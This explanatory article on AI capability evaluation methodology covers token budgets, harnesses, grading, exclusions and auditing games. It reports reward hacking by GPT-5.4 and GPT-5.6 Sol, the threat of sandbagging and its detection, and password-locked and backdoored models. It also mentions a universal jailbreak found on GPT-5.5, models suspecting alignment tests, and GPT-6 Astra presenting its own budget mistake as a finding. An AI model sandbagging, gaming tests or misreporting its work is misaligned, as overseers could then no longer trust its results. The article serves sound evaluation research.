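With the small budget, the three newest models look equally capable. The larger budget reveals most of the difference between them but still understates the newest model's capability. In practice the effect is more gradual, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in the tokens they need. But the budget affects newer models most, which helps explain why AISI found a steeper trend with more tokens.

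AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed all 32 steps with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every model at 10 million would have reported that none could complete the attack.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets at which a low score reflects the model and not the spending limit. To test whether a budget is large enough, AISI checks whether the model's reach has stopped growing as the budget rises. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two independent runs, which excludes single lucky successes.

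A flat curve can still mislead. The curve for completing The Last Ones would be flat at zero up to 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at the first flat stretch would miss every success. Counting completed steps partly solves this problem because it shows progress before the model finishes the whole task. But a curve can also level off because the harness limits the number of turns or loses track of earlier work, and then a larger token budget won't help.

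The minimum is also likely to rise as models improve. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while most of the newer ones kept improving. AISI cites a test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program and made progress that earlier models could not. Budgets of this size are expensive, so AISI is looking for ways to predict the results from cheaper runs.

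### Matching the harness to the claim

Whether a weak harness is a mistake depends on the claim. The harness is a defining setting in a claim such as "this model scores 40% in this harness". If the claim is about what the model can do when skilled people use it, the harness is an instrument setting, and a weak one makes the estimate too low. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends a different set-up for each.

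| Claim | Harness | Effort and budget |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: the system can do tasks of this type | The strongest credible one for this system | What a capable user would reasonably spend |
| Controlled comparison: one system does better than another | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance | The same for every system |
| Safeguard robustness: the protections withstand this kind of attacker | One built for the strongest credible attack | What the attacker could afford |

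A standard harness suits a comparison because any difference in scores then comes from the systems, not the set-up. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures time horizons using the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for every model in a batch. When METR enlarged its task set and moved to new software, it reported the change and retested models so that readers would not mistake a change in the measurement for progress.

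Testing every model in the same harness can badly understate what one of them can do. Suppose model A loses track of long tasks without compaction, while model B copes without it. In a shared harness without compaction, A solves 40% of the tasks and B solves 45%. With the best harness for each, A solves 70% and B solves 50%. The shared test correctly shows that B does better in that harness, but anyone who takes 40% as A's limit will underestimate A. Adding compaction to the shared harness would fix this example, but the next model might depend on some other feature. OpenAI considers it ideal but impractical to build a custom harness for every combination of task and system, so it also accepts a fixed set of harnesses that gives each system a reasonable chance.

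Tests of safeguards also need strong elicitation, but the effort goes into breaking the safeguards. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts built their own harness and found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that got the model to help across the harmful hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. If they had tried only simple prompts and failed, they could have concluded only that the safeguards resist simple prompts.

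### When failure supports "the model cannot"

A failed attempt is good evidence of inability if the evaluators worked at least as hard as the people they are worried about, if giving the model more tokens had stopped improving its results, and if the model was really trying. Early guidance concentrated on obvious faults. METR's 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation distinguished real failures from spurious ones, such as refusals or tool-use errors, that a little more work could fix. This is still good advice, but it doesn't settle what to conclude when a run stops at its token limit, because the evaluator can't see whether the model was close to succeeding.

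A model can also fail repeatedly by chance. If it succeeds in one run out of ten, it will fail 12 times in a row about 28% of the time, so a dozen failures don't rule out occasional success.

For a safety decision, the evaluator needs an upper bound on the harm a model could do once people are using it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two kinds of elicitation that can provide one. Human-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous other people could make the model if, for instance, they built a harness for it or trained it further. A team of testers stands in for these people, and the bound holds if the team is at least as capable as they are. One example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber and outperform the lone terrorists they stand in for.

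The same contractors could not match everyone who might improve a model over several years. Redwood Research therefore recommends repeating the tests as methods improve. This works while the developer keeps the model secure on its own servers and can restrict it if the results get worse. A developer that has published the model's parameters can repeat the tests but cannot take the model back.

Generalisation-bounding elicitation addresses the danger that the model itself behaves differently in real use, where something it encounters may bring out an ability that the test did not. The most worrying reason for such a difference is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to look safe. A model that does this can fool even a skilled team with a large budget.

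One approach is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. This training removes habits that affect many tasks, such as a general reluctance to help with anything harmful. It may not remove underperformance on a few crucial tasks, because it may not have included those tasks.

The other approach is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This removes deliberate underperformance only if the model also underperforms on the training examples and the training penalises it for doing so. Suppose an evaluator randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms only on the task of secretly cooperating with other AI systems, that task has a 50% chance of ending up in the test half, where training can't directly correct it.

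Training can also fail if people cannot demonstrate the task as well as the model could do it. A model might also learn to imitate their demonstrations but recognise that it did not write them, and still hold back when it produces its own answers. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations because it rewards the model for its own successful attempts. But a model could never try its best strategy, so training would never reward it. Redwood Research suggests that people could propose strategies and check that the model follows them, but they would have to guess which strategies are good.

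Redwood Research nevertheless expects training to remove much deliberate underperformance quickly, because "do not hold back" is a simple thing to learn. Evaluators can test this with reference models, for example by training a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, then checking whether elicitation recovers it without the password. Success on several such models would be good evidence for an elicitation method. But, as with models trained to deceive, underperformance that arises by itself might work differently from the trained kind. The test also can't cover abilities that nobody has seen a model use.

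Suspicious patterns in scores may also help. A score far below the trend for earlier models would deserve investigation, and so would a model that fails easy tasks but passes hard ones. These checks require some idea of what score to expect. Redwood Research admits that it doesn't know how good models should be at manipulating their own activations to fool a probe, so a model that hid this ability might go unnoticed.

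Redwood Research also argued that models of the time were unlikely to sandbag because they could barely reason about such strategies. Later evidence makes this less reassuring. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, so it did not appear to sandbag. But in 52% of samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a control group without the threat. A model that suspects such a test may have a reason to perform well on it, which makes the good result harder to interpret.

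### How much effort is realistic

Evaluators can also err by giving a model far more money and help than any attacker would have, and so report a risk that hardly exists in practice. OpenAI raises this concern about tests of safeguards, where an excessive budget could make a weakness look more likely or more severe than it is.

In April 2026, a personal blog made a similar argument about The Last Ones. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in only 3 of 10 attempts. The expected cost of one success is

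cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

At a success rate of 30%, the cost came to about $2,900 to $3,500. The blog estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours and charge $1,750 to $2,625, so an attacker would spend less by hiring the expert.

The comparison depends heavily on the human estimate. If the work takes 20 hours, as AISI says in its post on compute, the same hourly rates come to $2,500 to $3,800, and the expert no longer has a clear advantage. The argument also assumes that the attacker can find an expert willing to commit a crime. Prices also change quickly, and by December the median cost of a successful run on a harder network had fallen to $168.

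A more lasting objection is that an evaluation may give the model help it would not get in real use. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing more than one answer raised the success rate by 25 points if the harness gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points if it did not. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback realistic where the user has some other way to check an answer, such as by running code. A hacker can usually tell whether an intrusion has worked, but someone asking for expert advice often can't tell whether it is right, so scores with feedback would overstate what that person could achieve.

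Reporting the whole curve of scores against budget deals with much of the problem. Scores at high budgets show what a well-funded group could do, and scores at low budgets show what almost anyone could do. Readers can then choose the point that matches the attacker they have in mind, though they may need to choose again within months, because falling prices let every attacker reach higher points on the curve.

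### The December 2026 cyber result

AISI's most difficult hacking test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. Unlike The Last Ones, another AISI test, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for models to find, and its security was stronger. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result shows what the models can do but not whether the public versions would agree to do it.

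| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The count for GPT-6 Astra excludes a twelfth run that an infrastructure fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is unlikely to be luck, since a model with a 75% chance of success on each run would succeed in all 12 runs only about 3% of the time.

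GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the newer models under the test conditions, but its failures do not show that it is incapable of breaking into such a network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

AISI also disclosed that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login details, but they effectively started as an attacker with a foothold in the network. AISI had meant to test whether a model could get in and then take control, but the results mainly show that the models could take control once partly inside. Readers could not have detected this from the run counts alone, because a very capable model might also succeed in all 12 runs from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting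 points separately in the next version.

Other conditions also limit what the result implies for real companies. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff to notice the intrusion and respond. It was smaller than most company networks and had no real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. Thesis9 reports that AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because it believes the models can do more than this test required.

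The security company Irregular had also tested GPT-6 Astra. In its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. The two evaluations do not contradict each other, because they used different targets and the foothold in Zero Energy may account for some of the difference. But AISI's report is evidence against concluding from Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra could not defeat a well-defended network.

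## Decoding, repeated attempts, grading and exclusions

After choosing a harness and a token budget and running the model, an evaluator still has to turn the transcripts into one number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR does this for a time horizon. METR runs a model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. Its staff restart runs that broke for technical reasons, repair faulty tasks, search the transcripts for cheating, review the suspicious ones and fit a curve to the results. This usually takes at least one to two weeks. In March 2026 METR corrected a regularisation mistake in the curve fitting that had affected its measurements.

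### Temperature

Runs of the same task differ partly because of decoding, the step that turns a model's calculations into text. The model computes a score z for every possible next token, and the software picks token i at random with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. A low temperature favours the highest-scoring tokens, and a high temperature spreads the choice more widely. Suppose the first token settles how a model responds to a harmful request, and at temperature 1 it starts a refusal 90% of the time and a harmful answer 10% of the time. At temperature 2, harmful answers rise to 25%, and at 0.5 they fall to 1.2%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the model refuses however often the evaluator asks.

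Any claim about how often a model does something therefore depends on the temperature setting. An evaluator who tests only at temperature 0 could miss behaviour that users see every day at temperature 1.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs either. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of how language models judge invented words, notes that models accessed through the cloud vary between runs at this setting. Rounding is a likely cause. Computers round the results of additions, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one is chosen, and this can change the rest of the text.

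Repeating a prompt also measures only one kind of variation. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates sampling stability, a model's consistency across runs of the same prompt, from perturbation stability, its consistency when seemingly irrelevant details of the prompt change. An evaluator who runs one wording a thousand times will know the rate for that wording precisely, but the rate for another wording could be quite different.

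### Any success or every success

Suppose a model solves a task in two out of six runs, an average success rate of 33%. The evaluator could instead report pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, or pass^3, the chance that all three succeed. With n runs and c successes, the usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. There are 20 ways to choose three runs from six. Four of them contain no success, so pass@3 is 80%. None contains three successes, so pass^3 is 0%. The same six runs therefore support a score of 33%, 80% or 0%.

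The gap between occasional and consistent success can be large even on easy questions. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. The least consistent model scored about 99% for occasional success and about 19% for consistent success.

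Kelly and colleagues required each family of prompts to start from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. These figures therefore probably understate how reliable models are on simple questions in general.

An evaluator who knows only a model's average success rate cannot work out what share of tasks it would solve at least once, or every time, in repeated attempts, because attempts at the same task are not independent. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance on each mixed task was 50%, it would solve about 66% of all the tasks at least once in six runs, and 34% every time. Someone who knew only the 50% average and assumed independent attempts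 would predict 98% and 2%.

The right score depends on the risk. If an attacker can retry freely and recognise success, one success may be enough, so pass@k is the better measure. A company that relies on a model to run a safety check unsupervised needs the model to succeed every time, so pass^k is more relevant.

### Attack success rates

Evaluators commonly measure how well a model's safeguards hold up by the attack success rate, the share of attempts to get harmful help that succeed, but they differ on what counts as one attempt. If an attack has a 2% chance of working each time, the same safeguards have an attack success rate of 2% when each try is counted separately, and 87% when 100 independent tries count as one attempt that succeeds if any of them works (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

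A report that gives only the average success rate also leaves out how the successes are distributed across requests. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 harmful requests 100 times each and gets harmful help in 200 of the 10,000 attempts, an average of 2%. If every request has the same 2% chance, a persistent attacker will eventually succeed with most of them. But if two requests work every time and the other 98 never do, extra attempts gain the attacker nothing, and the developer has two specific failures to fix.

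Counting a set of attempts as a success if any one of them succeeds also magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful reply still has a 63% chance of at least one reported success in 100 attempts, if the errors are independent. Someone therefore has to check every reported success, because checking only a sample would not remove the problem.

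The choice of requests also affects the results. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a document published with the model, OpenAI reports the share of replies that contain nothing its policies forbid. It built the test from cases that its existing models did not handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A developer that keeps replacing solved cases with harder ones could report a steady error rate while its models become much safer.

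### Model graders

A program can check whether code passes its tests, but judging whether a reply is harmful or an essay is good requires a person or another model. Evaluators usually choose a model because there is too much for people to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), an AISI paper on software for analysing transcripts, examines one attempt by an AI agent to write a research paper. The attempt involved 79 helper agents and almost 13 million generated tokens.

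The evaluator has to choose the grading model, its instructions and the rubric, which lists what a good or harmful answer contains. Pilditch and colleagues add the unit of analysis to these choices, since a grader can judge single actions, chains of actions or the model's written reasoning. An agent that copies a password and later uses it might look harmless at each step but not over the whole sequence.

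Even with all these choices fixed, a grader may give different verdicts on the same replies. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, used the model Kimi K3 at temperature 0 to judge whether 100 replies were usable. Four successive passes accepted 57, 46, 49 and 52 replies. Thirteen verdicts changed between the first two passes, all on borderline replies, and because the total fell by 11, twelve of them must have changed from usable to unusable. Independent random changes would rarely be so one-sided, so something that affected many verdicts at once may have differed between the passes. The model's developers now report the average of several passes and treat differences of a few points as unresolved.

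Replacing one grader with another, or rewording its instructions, can have two effects. If the new version is equally stricter with every model, all the scores move but the ranking stays the same. If it is stricter with some models than with others, the ranking can change. In symbols,

score = model's level + grader's leniency + interaction

where the interaction is the extra leniency that a grader shows to a particular model. Zhang's comparison of grading instructions contained both effects. Between the two wordings that reversed the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, their harmful rates rose by about 9 points on average. Sonnet's rose by 3.9 points more than GLM-5's, which was enough to swap them.

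An evaluator can estimate these terms by having several graders, including people, score the same outputs. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* lists a July 2025 statistical framework for assessing the reliability of model graders while answering the evaluator's main research question. Doing both together lets uncertainty about the grader carry over into the result. A separate check might show that a grader agrees with people 90% of the time, but it would not show whether the grader's mistakes favour one of the models being compared.

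The choice of grader does not always matter much. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese financial exams, used Claude Opus 5.5 as a second grader for 128 answers from each model. The two graders' scores correlated at 0.94, and using the second grader changed no model's overall score by more than 1.7 points and did not change the ranking. *LUDIUS* (2026), which tests whether robots behave appropriately around people, repeated the grading of 273 episodes and got the same outcome for each one. Its grader agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of sampled rubric items, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

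Both benchmarks give the grader fairly specific criteria. Zhang's results varied most on copyright, where the instructions left open whether a paraphrase counts as harmful. The choice of grader therefore probably matters most when the definition of harm is vague. Before trusting an attack success rate, an evaluator should test the grader on replies that partly comply, since almost any grader can recognise a flat refusal.

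Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement between graders is evidence of reliability but not of validity. Two models might both mistake a confident but useless recipe for a dangerous one, and adding a third model with the same weakness would only make the verdict look more certain.

### Grading by hand

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has its staff grade models on the group's everyday work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

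The change of grader cannot by itself explain this gap, because the tasks changed too. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, an earlier report on the same project, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. They found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on open-ended work. Epoch would need to have both people and a program grade the same outputs to isolate the effect of the grader.

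The hand-graded percentage is the share of rubric items that an output satisfies, and some items are much easier than others. Hong and colleagues stress that an output scoring 65% still fails the task, because a manager would reject or revise it. If Epoch counted only tasks completed to an employee's standard, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would tie again, with zero each.

Human graders can be unreliable too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews over a century of evidence on exam marking. In 1912 and 1913, teachers who marked identical papers gave scores that varied by dozens of points. In a more recent study, 28 people who graded programming work with a shared rubric showed almost no agreement, and individual graders were inconsistent when they re-marked the same work. Epoch's staff know their own work far better than an outside marker would, which should help, but a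 17-point gap is stronger evidence if several people grade the outputs without knowing which model produced them.

### Excluding runs and tasks

An evaluator may also find that some results should not count. According to OpenAI, METR's runs of GPT-5.4 at first implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. When METR stopped counting these as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

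METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon for a 50% success rate in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
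| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The confidence interval in the first row extends only to 40 hours, so it contains neither of the other two estimates. It describes the uncertainty that remains once the rule is fixed, so a reader who saw only that row would greatly underestimate how uncertain the result was. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

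A simplified curve shows why the rule has such a large effect. Suppose the chance of success on a task of t hours is 1/(1 + t/h), where h is the time horizon. If a model succeeds on a share p of its runs, then

h = t × p / (1 − p)

In ten runs on 16-hour tasks, a model might fail two, solve four honestly and pass four by cheating. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40% and a horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding those runs gives 67% and 32 hours, and counting them as successes gives 80% and 64 hours. The horizon grows much faster than the success rate because the formula divides by the share of failures. METR's task set also has few very long tasks for estimating the curve, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

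Counting a cheating run as a failure makes sense if the evaluator wants to know whether a user could hand over the task and get working software. But it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the run instead assumes that the model would have done about as well on those runs as on the others, which is doubtful if models cheat more on tasks that are hard for them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the runs also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break out of restrictions might reasonably treat cheating as evidence of a dangerous skill.

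All three figures also depend on finding the cheating, because any that is missed counts as success. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs, and several people review them. METR believes the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might have given a different time horizon for the same model.

Experts who checked six benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flaws in all of them, including wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes, which made the models look substantially worse than they were. Suppose 20 of 100 questions have wrong reference answers, and a model gets credit for 72 of the other 80 and none of the 20. Its published score is 72%. Dropping the faulty questions raises the score to 90%. Correcting the reference answers instead raises it to 87% if the model was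 right on 15 of the 20.

The researchers dropped the faulty questions from four of the benchmarks, so those benchmarks' scores before and after the audit cover different questions. An audit that checks only the questions a model failed can only raise the model's score. A fair audit also has to check the answers that were marked correct, because some may have been graded against a wrong reference answer.

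Hong and colleagues at Epoch made the opposite kind of exclusion when they removed a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. The exclusion keeps the test focused on work that models cannot yet do, but it lowers the average score and hides a task that Epoch has already partly automated.

Evaluators must also choose whether to count runs that return nothing as failures or exclude them. When Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to carry out a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If 39 of every 100 runs had succeeded, the success rate would be 39% with the empty runs counted as failures and 50% with them excluded. Neither figure would be sound, because a small budget tends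 to cut off the hardest questions first. The remedy is to raise the budget and rerun the experiment.

### Which decisions can come before the results

Before seeing any scores, an evaluator can choose the temperature, the number of attempts and how to combine them, the grader and its rubric, and whether to drop a task once models can do it. None of these choices requires knowing how a particular model performed, so an evaluator who changes one afterwards should have to explain why.

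Exclusions are harder to settle in advance because nobody can list every way a model might cheat or a task might break. METR counted cheating as failure, but reviewers still had to decide which runs were cheating. An evaluator can define cheating and broken tasks in general terms beforehand, name who will apply the definitions, and require them to review successes and failures equally closely. Ideally, the reviewers would not know how each decision affects the score.

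The same applies to grading long transcripts. In the software that Pilditch and colleagues describe, evaluators set a closed list of behaviour labels for each type of evaluation and reuse it across runs. If an agent does something that fits none of the labels, the evaluator must revise the list, but the software records the definitions so that others can compare versions.

When a decision has to wait for the results, the evaluator can publish the score under each reasonable rule, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimates ranged from 11 hours to over 270, so METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

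## How far skilled teams disagree on the same evidence

METR calculated three very different time horizons from the same runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of treating cheating. Readers usually get one number from one team and can't tell how much another team's would have differed. Researchers have studied such disagreement by giving many teams the same data and comparing their answers, and by hiding a property in an AI model and asking teams to find it. The second method also lets researchers check which teams are right.

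### One dataset, many teams

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Expressed as odds ratios, the teams' estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a higher ratio means that dark-skinned players had higher odds of a red card. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant association.

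The yes-or-no answers make the disagreement look larger than it was. Twenty of the 29 estimates lay between 1.18 and 1.48, and the two highest were very imprecise. One of these, 2.93, had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. Two teams both estimated 1.28, but only one result was significant because the other had a wider interval that included 1.

Some teams were far too sure of their numbers. One gave an interval of 1.70 to 1.72 and another gave 1.00 to 1.03. Both had the same data, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. Like METR's confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, these intervals left out the uncertainty about which method to use.

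In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses, each about activity in a particular region of the brain. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority about a hypothesis, where an even split would be 50%. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result. For three others only about 6% did, and for the remaining five between 21% and 37% did.

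Each team also submitted a map of how strongly every point in the brain responded, and most of these maps were more alike than the verdicts were. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that small differences look like contradictions because researchers habitually hide everything below the significance threshold. They cite a reanalysis of the same 70-team project that showed the results in full and found them more consistent than researchers had realized.

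The verdicts still varied about as much when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one threshold and one definition of each region to all the maps, presumably because many results lay close to the threshold. When they pooled the maps, the combined evidence supported four of the hypotheses. Most teams had individually reported no significant result for three of those four, so a majority vote would have missed the evidence for them. Evidence could be lost in the same way if several evaluators tested the safety of one model and each published only a pass or a fail.

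### Whether experience narrows the spread

Of the 61 analysts in the football study, 38 had doctorates and 24 had published on statistics or research methods. Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither expertise nor prior beliefs about referees readily explained the differences in results. The analysts' ratings of the quality of one another's methods did not explain the differences either. In the brain-scan study, 69 of the 70 teams had published research using this kind of scan, so inexperience is unlikely to explain much of their disagreement.

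A more recent study did find a link with experience. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, Yücel, Luke and colleagues (2025) asked 38 teams to analyse recordings of brain activity made with near-infrared light. Nearly 80% of the teams agreed on the results for whole groups of participants. Teams more confident in their analysis agreed with one another more, and confidence tended to rise with years of experience.

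However, agreement was highest for hypotheses that earlier research strongly supported, such as the hypothesis that speech activates a region involved in hearing. Experienced researchers might therefore agree because they are more skilled or because they share expectations that influence their analysis. None of the three studies had a known correct answer to check results against, so they can't show which explanation is right.

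### Blind audits of models with a hidden property

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden property, and another group, who don't know what it is, tries to find it. The first group knows the property, so it can check the other's answer. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, using a model they had trained to exploit its reward system and conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

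The teams did not all have the same access and tools, so the one that failed was not necessarily less skilled. Four teams are also too few to show how often skilled auditors succeed. Three successes in four are compatible with a long-run success rate from about 19% to 99%. The game included no harmless models, so it could not show how often the teams would have wrongly flagged one.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also tested for false accusations. At AISI, a red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless, but the red team had trained two of them to behave oddly and disguised the third. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, then another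 80 in which it could also train the models. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless, with a habit of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
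| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks, with Baobab's odd habits | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team was right about only one of the five models. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because it was more confident that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning tasks (92%), where Oak was performing at full ability, than on the hacking tasks (75%), where Oak really was sandbagging.

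The second phase raised the official score to two out of five, which is still worse than guessing. The blue team gave Maple and Oak the same 49% probability of sandbagging, just below the cut-off, so its answer counted as correct for Maple, which was harmless, and wrong for Oak, which was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say the team probably exaggerated its confidence, because winning required at least 90% for every sandbagger and at most 50% for every harmless model.

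### Which methods worked

Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained Cedar to copy the mistakes of a real, weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like honest failures. Yew was that weaker model with extra layers that did nothing, but the blue team expected it to perform better and found its mistakes suspicious. Changing the prompt didn't work either, because some harmless models improved at least as much as the sandbaggers.

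The probes gave clearer evidence. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tasks, and no other model's were as consistently high. But the blue team gave the probes little weight because it was not sure what they were detecting. Its caution was reasonable, since double negatives also triggered the probes. When the team checked the probes by telling each model to sandbag, Oak's scores did not rise, so the team rightly ignored the probe on Oak.

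Maple looked deceptive partly because of the baseline the blue team used. The team decided what counted as a high score by comparing each model's scores with those on a small set of ordinary conversations. When the researchers used a larger and more varied set after the game, Maple's scores no longer stood out. A blue team with a better baseline could have avoided this false alarm without changing the probe.

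Training each model on a single correct answer to a test question was the most effective method. It fully restored Cedar's performance and led the blue team to identify it. The blue team ran out of time to try the method on Oak, where it would have raised the score on the hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points. The method was less reliable for detecting sandbagging than for removing it, because it also raised Baobab's score on a difficult science test by 10 points. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do does not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

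The result therefore depended on hours, tools and how well the red team had hidden the sandbagging, as well as on judgement. In an earlier practice game with easier models, the blue team had 40 person-hours, yet it accused no harmless models and caught one of the two sandbagging models. With one blue team and ten models across both games, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate a detection rate. To isolate skill, researchers would need to give many teams the same models, tools and time.

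### AI agents as auditors

People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used the same agent throughout to compare different tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

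With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%, and the worst, which was meant to make the model more honest, lowered it to 22.3%. How the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour mattered about as much. Averaged over all tools, success was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. A team's success in one auditing game is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with other tools or a different kind of model.

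The best tool had a second model write many openings for ordinary text, outside the chat format, and collected the continuations from the model under investigation. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool. The agent also missed evidence it had. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and failed to identify the cheating. The blue team at AISI made a similar mistake when it disregarded the probe results for Cedar.

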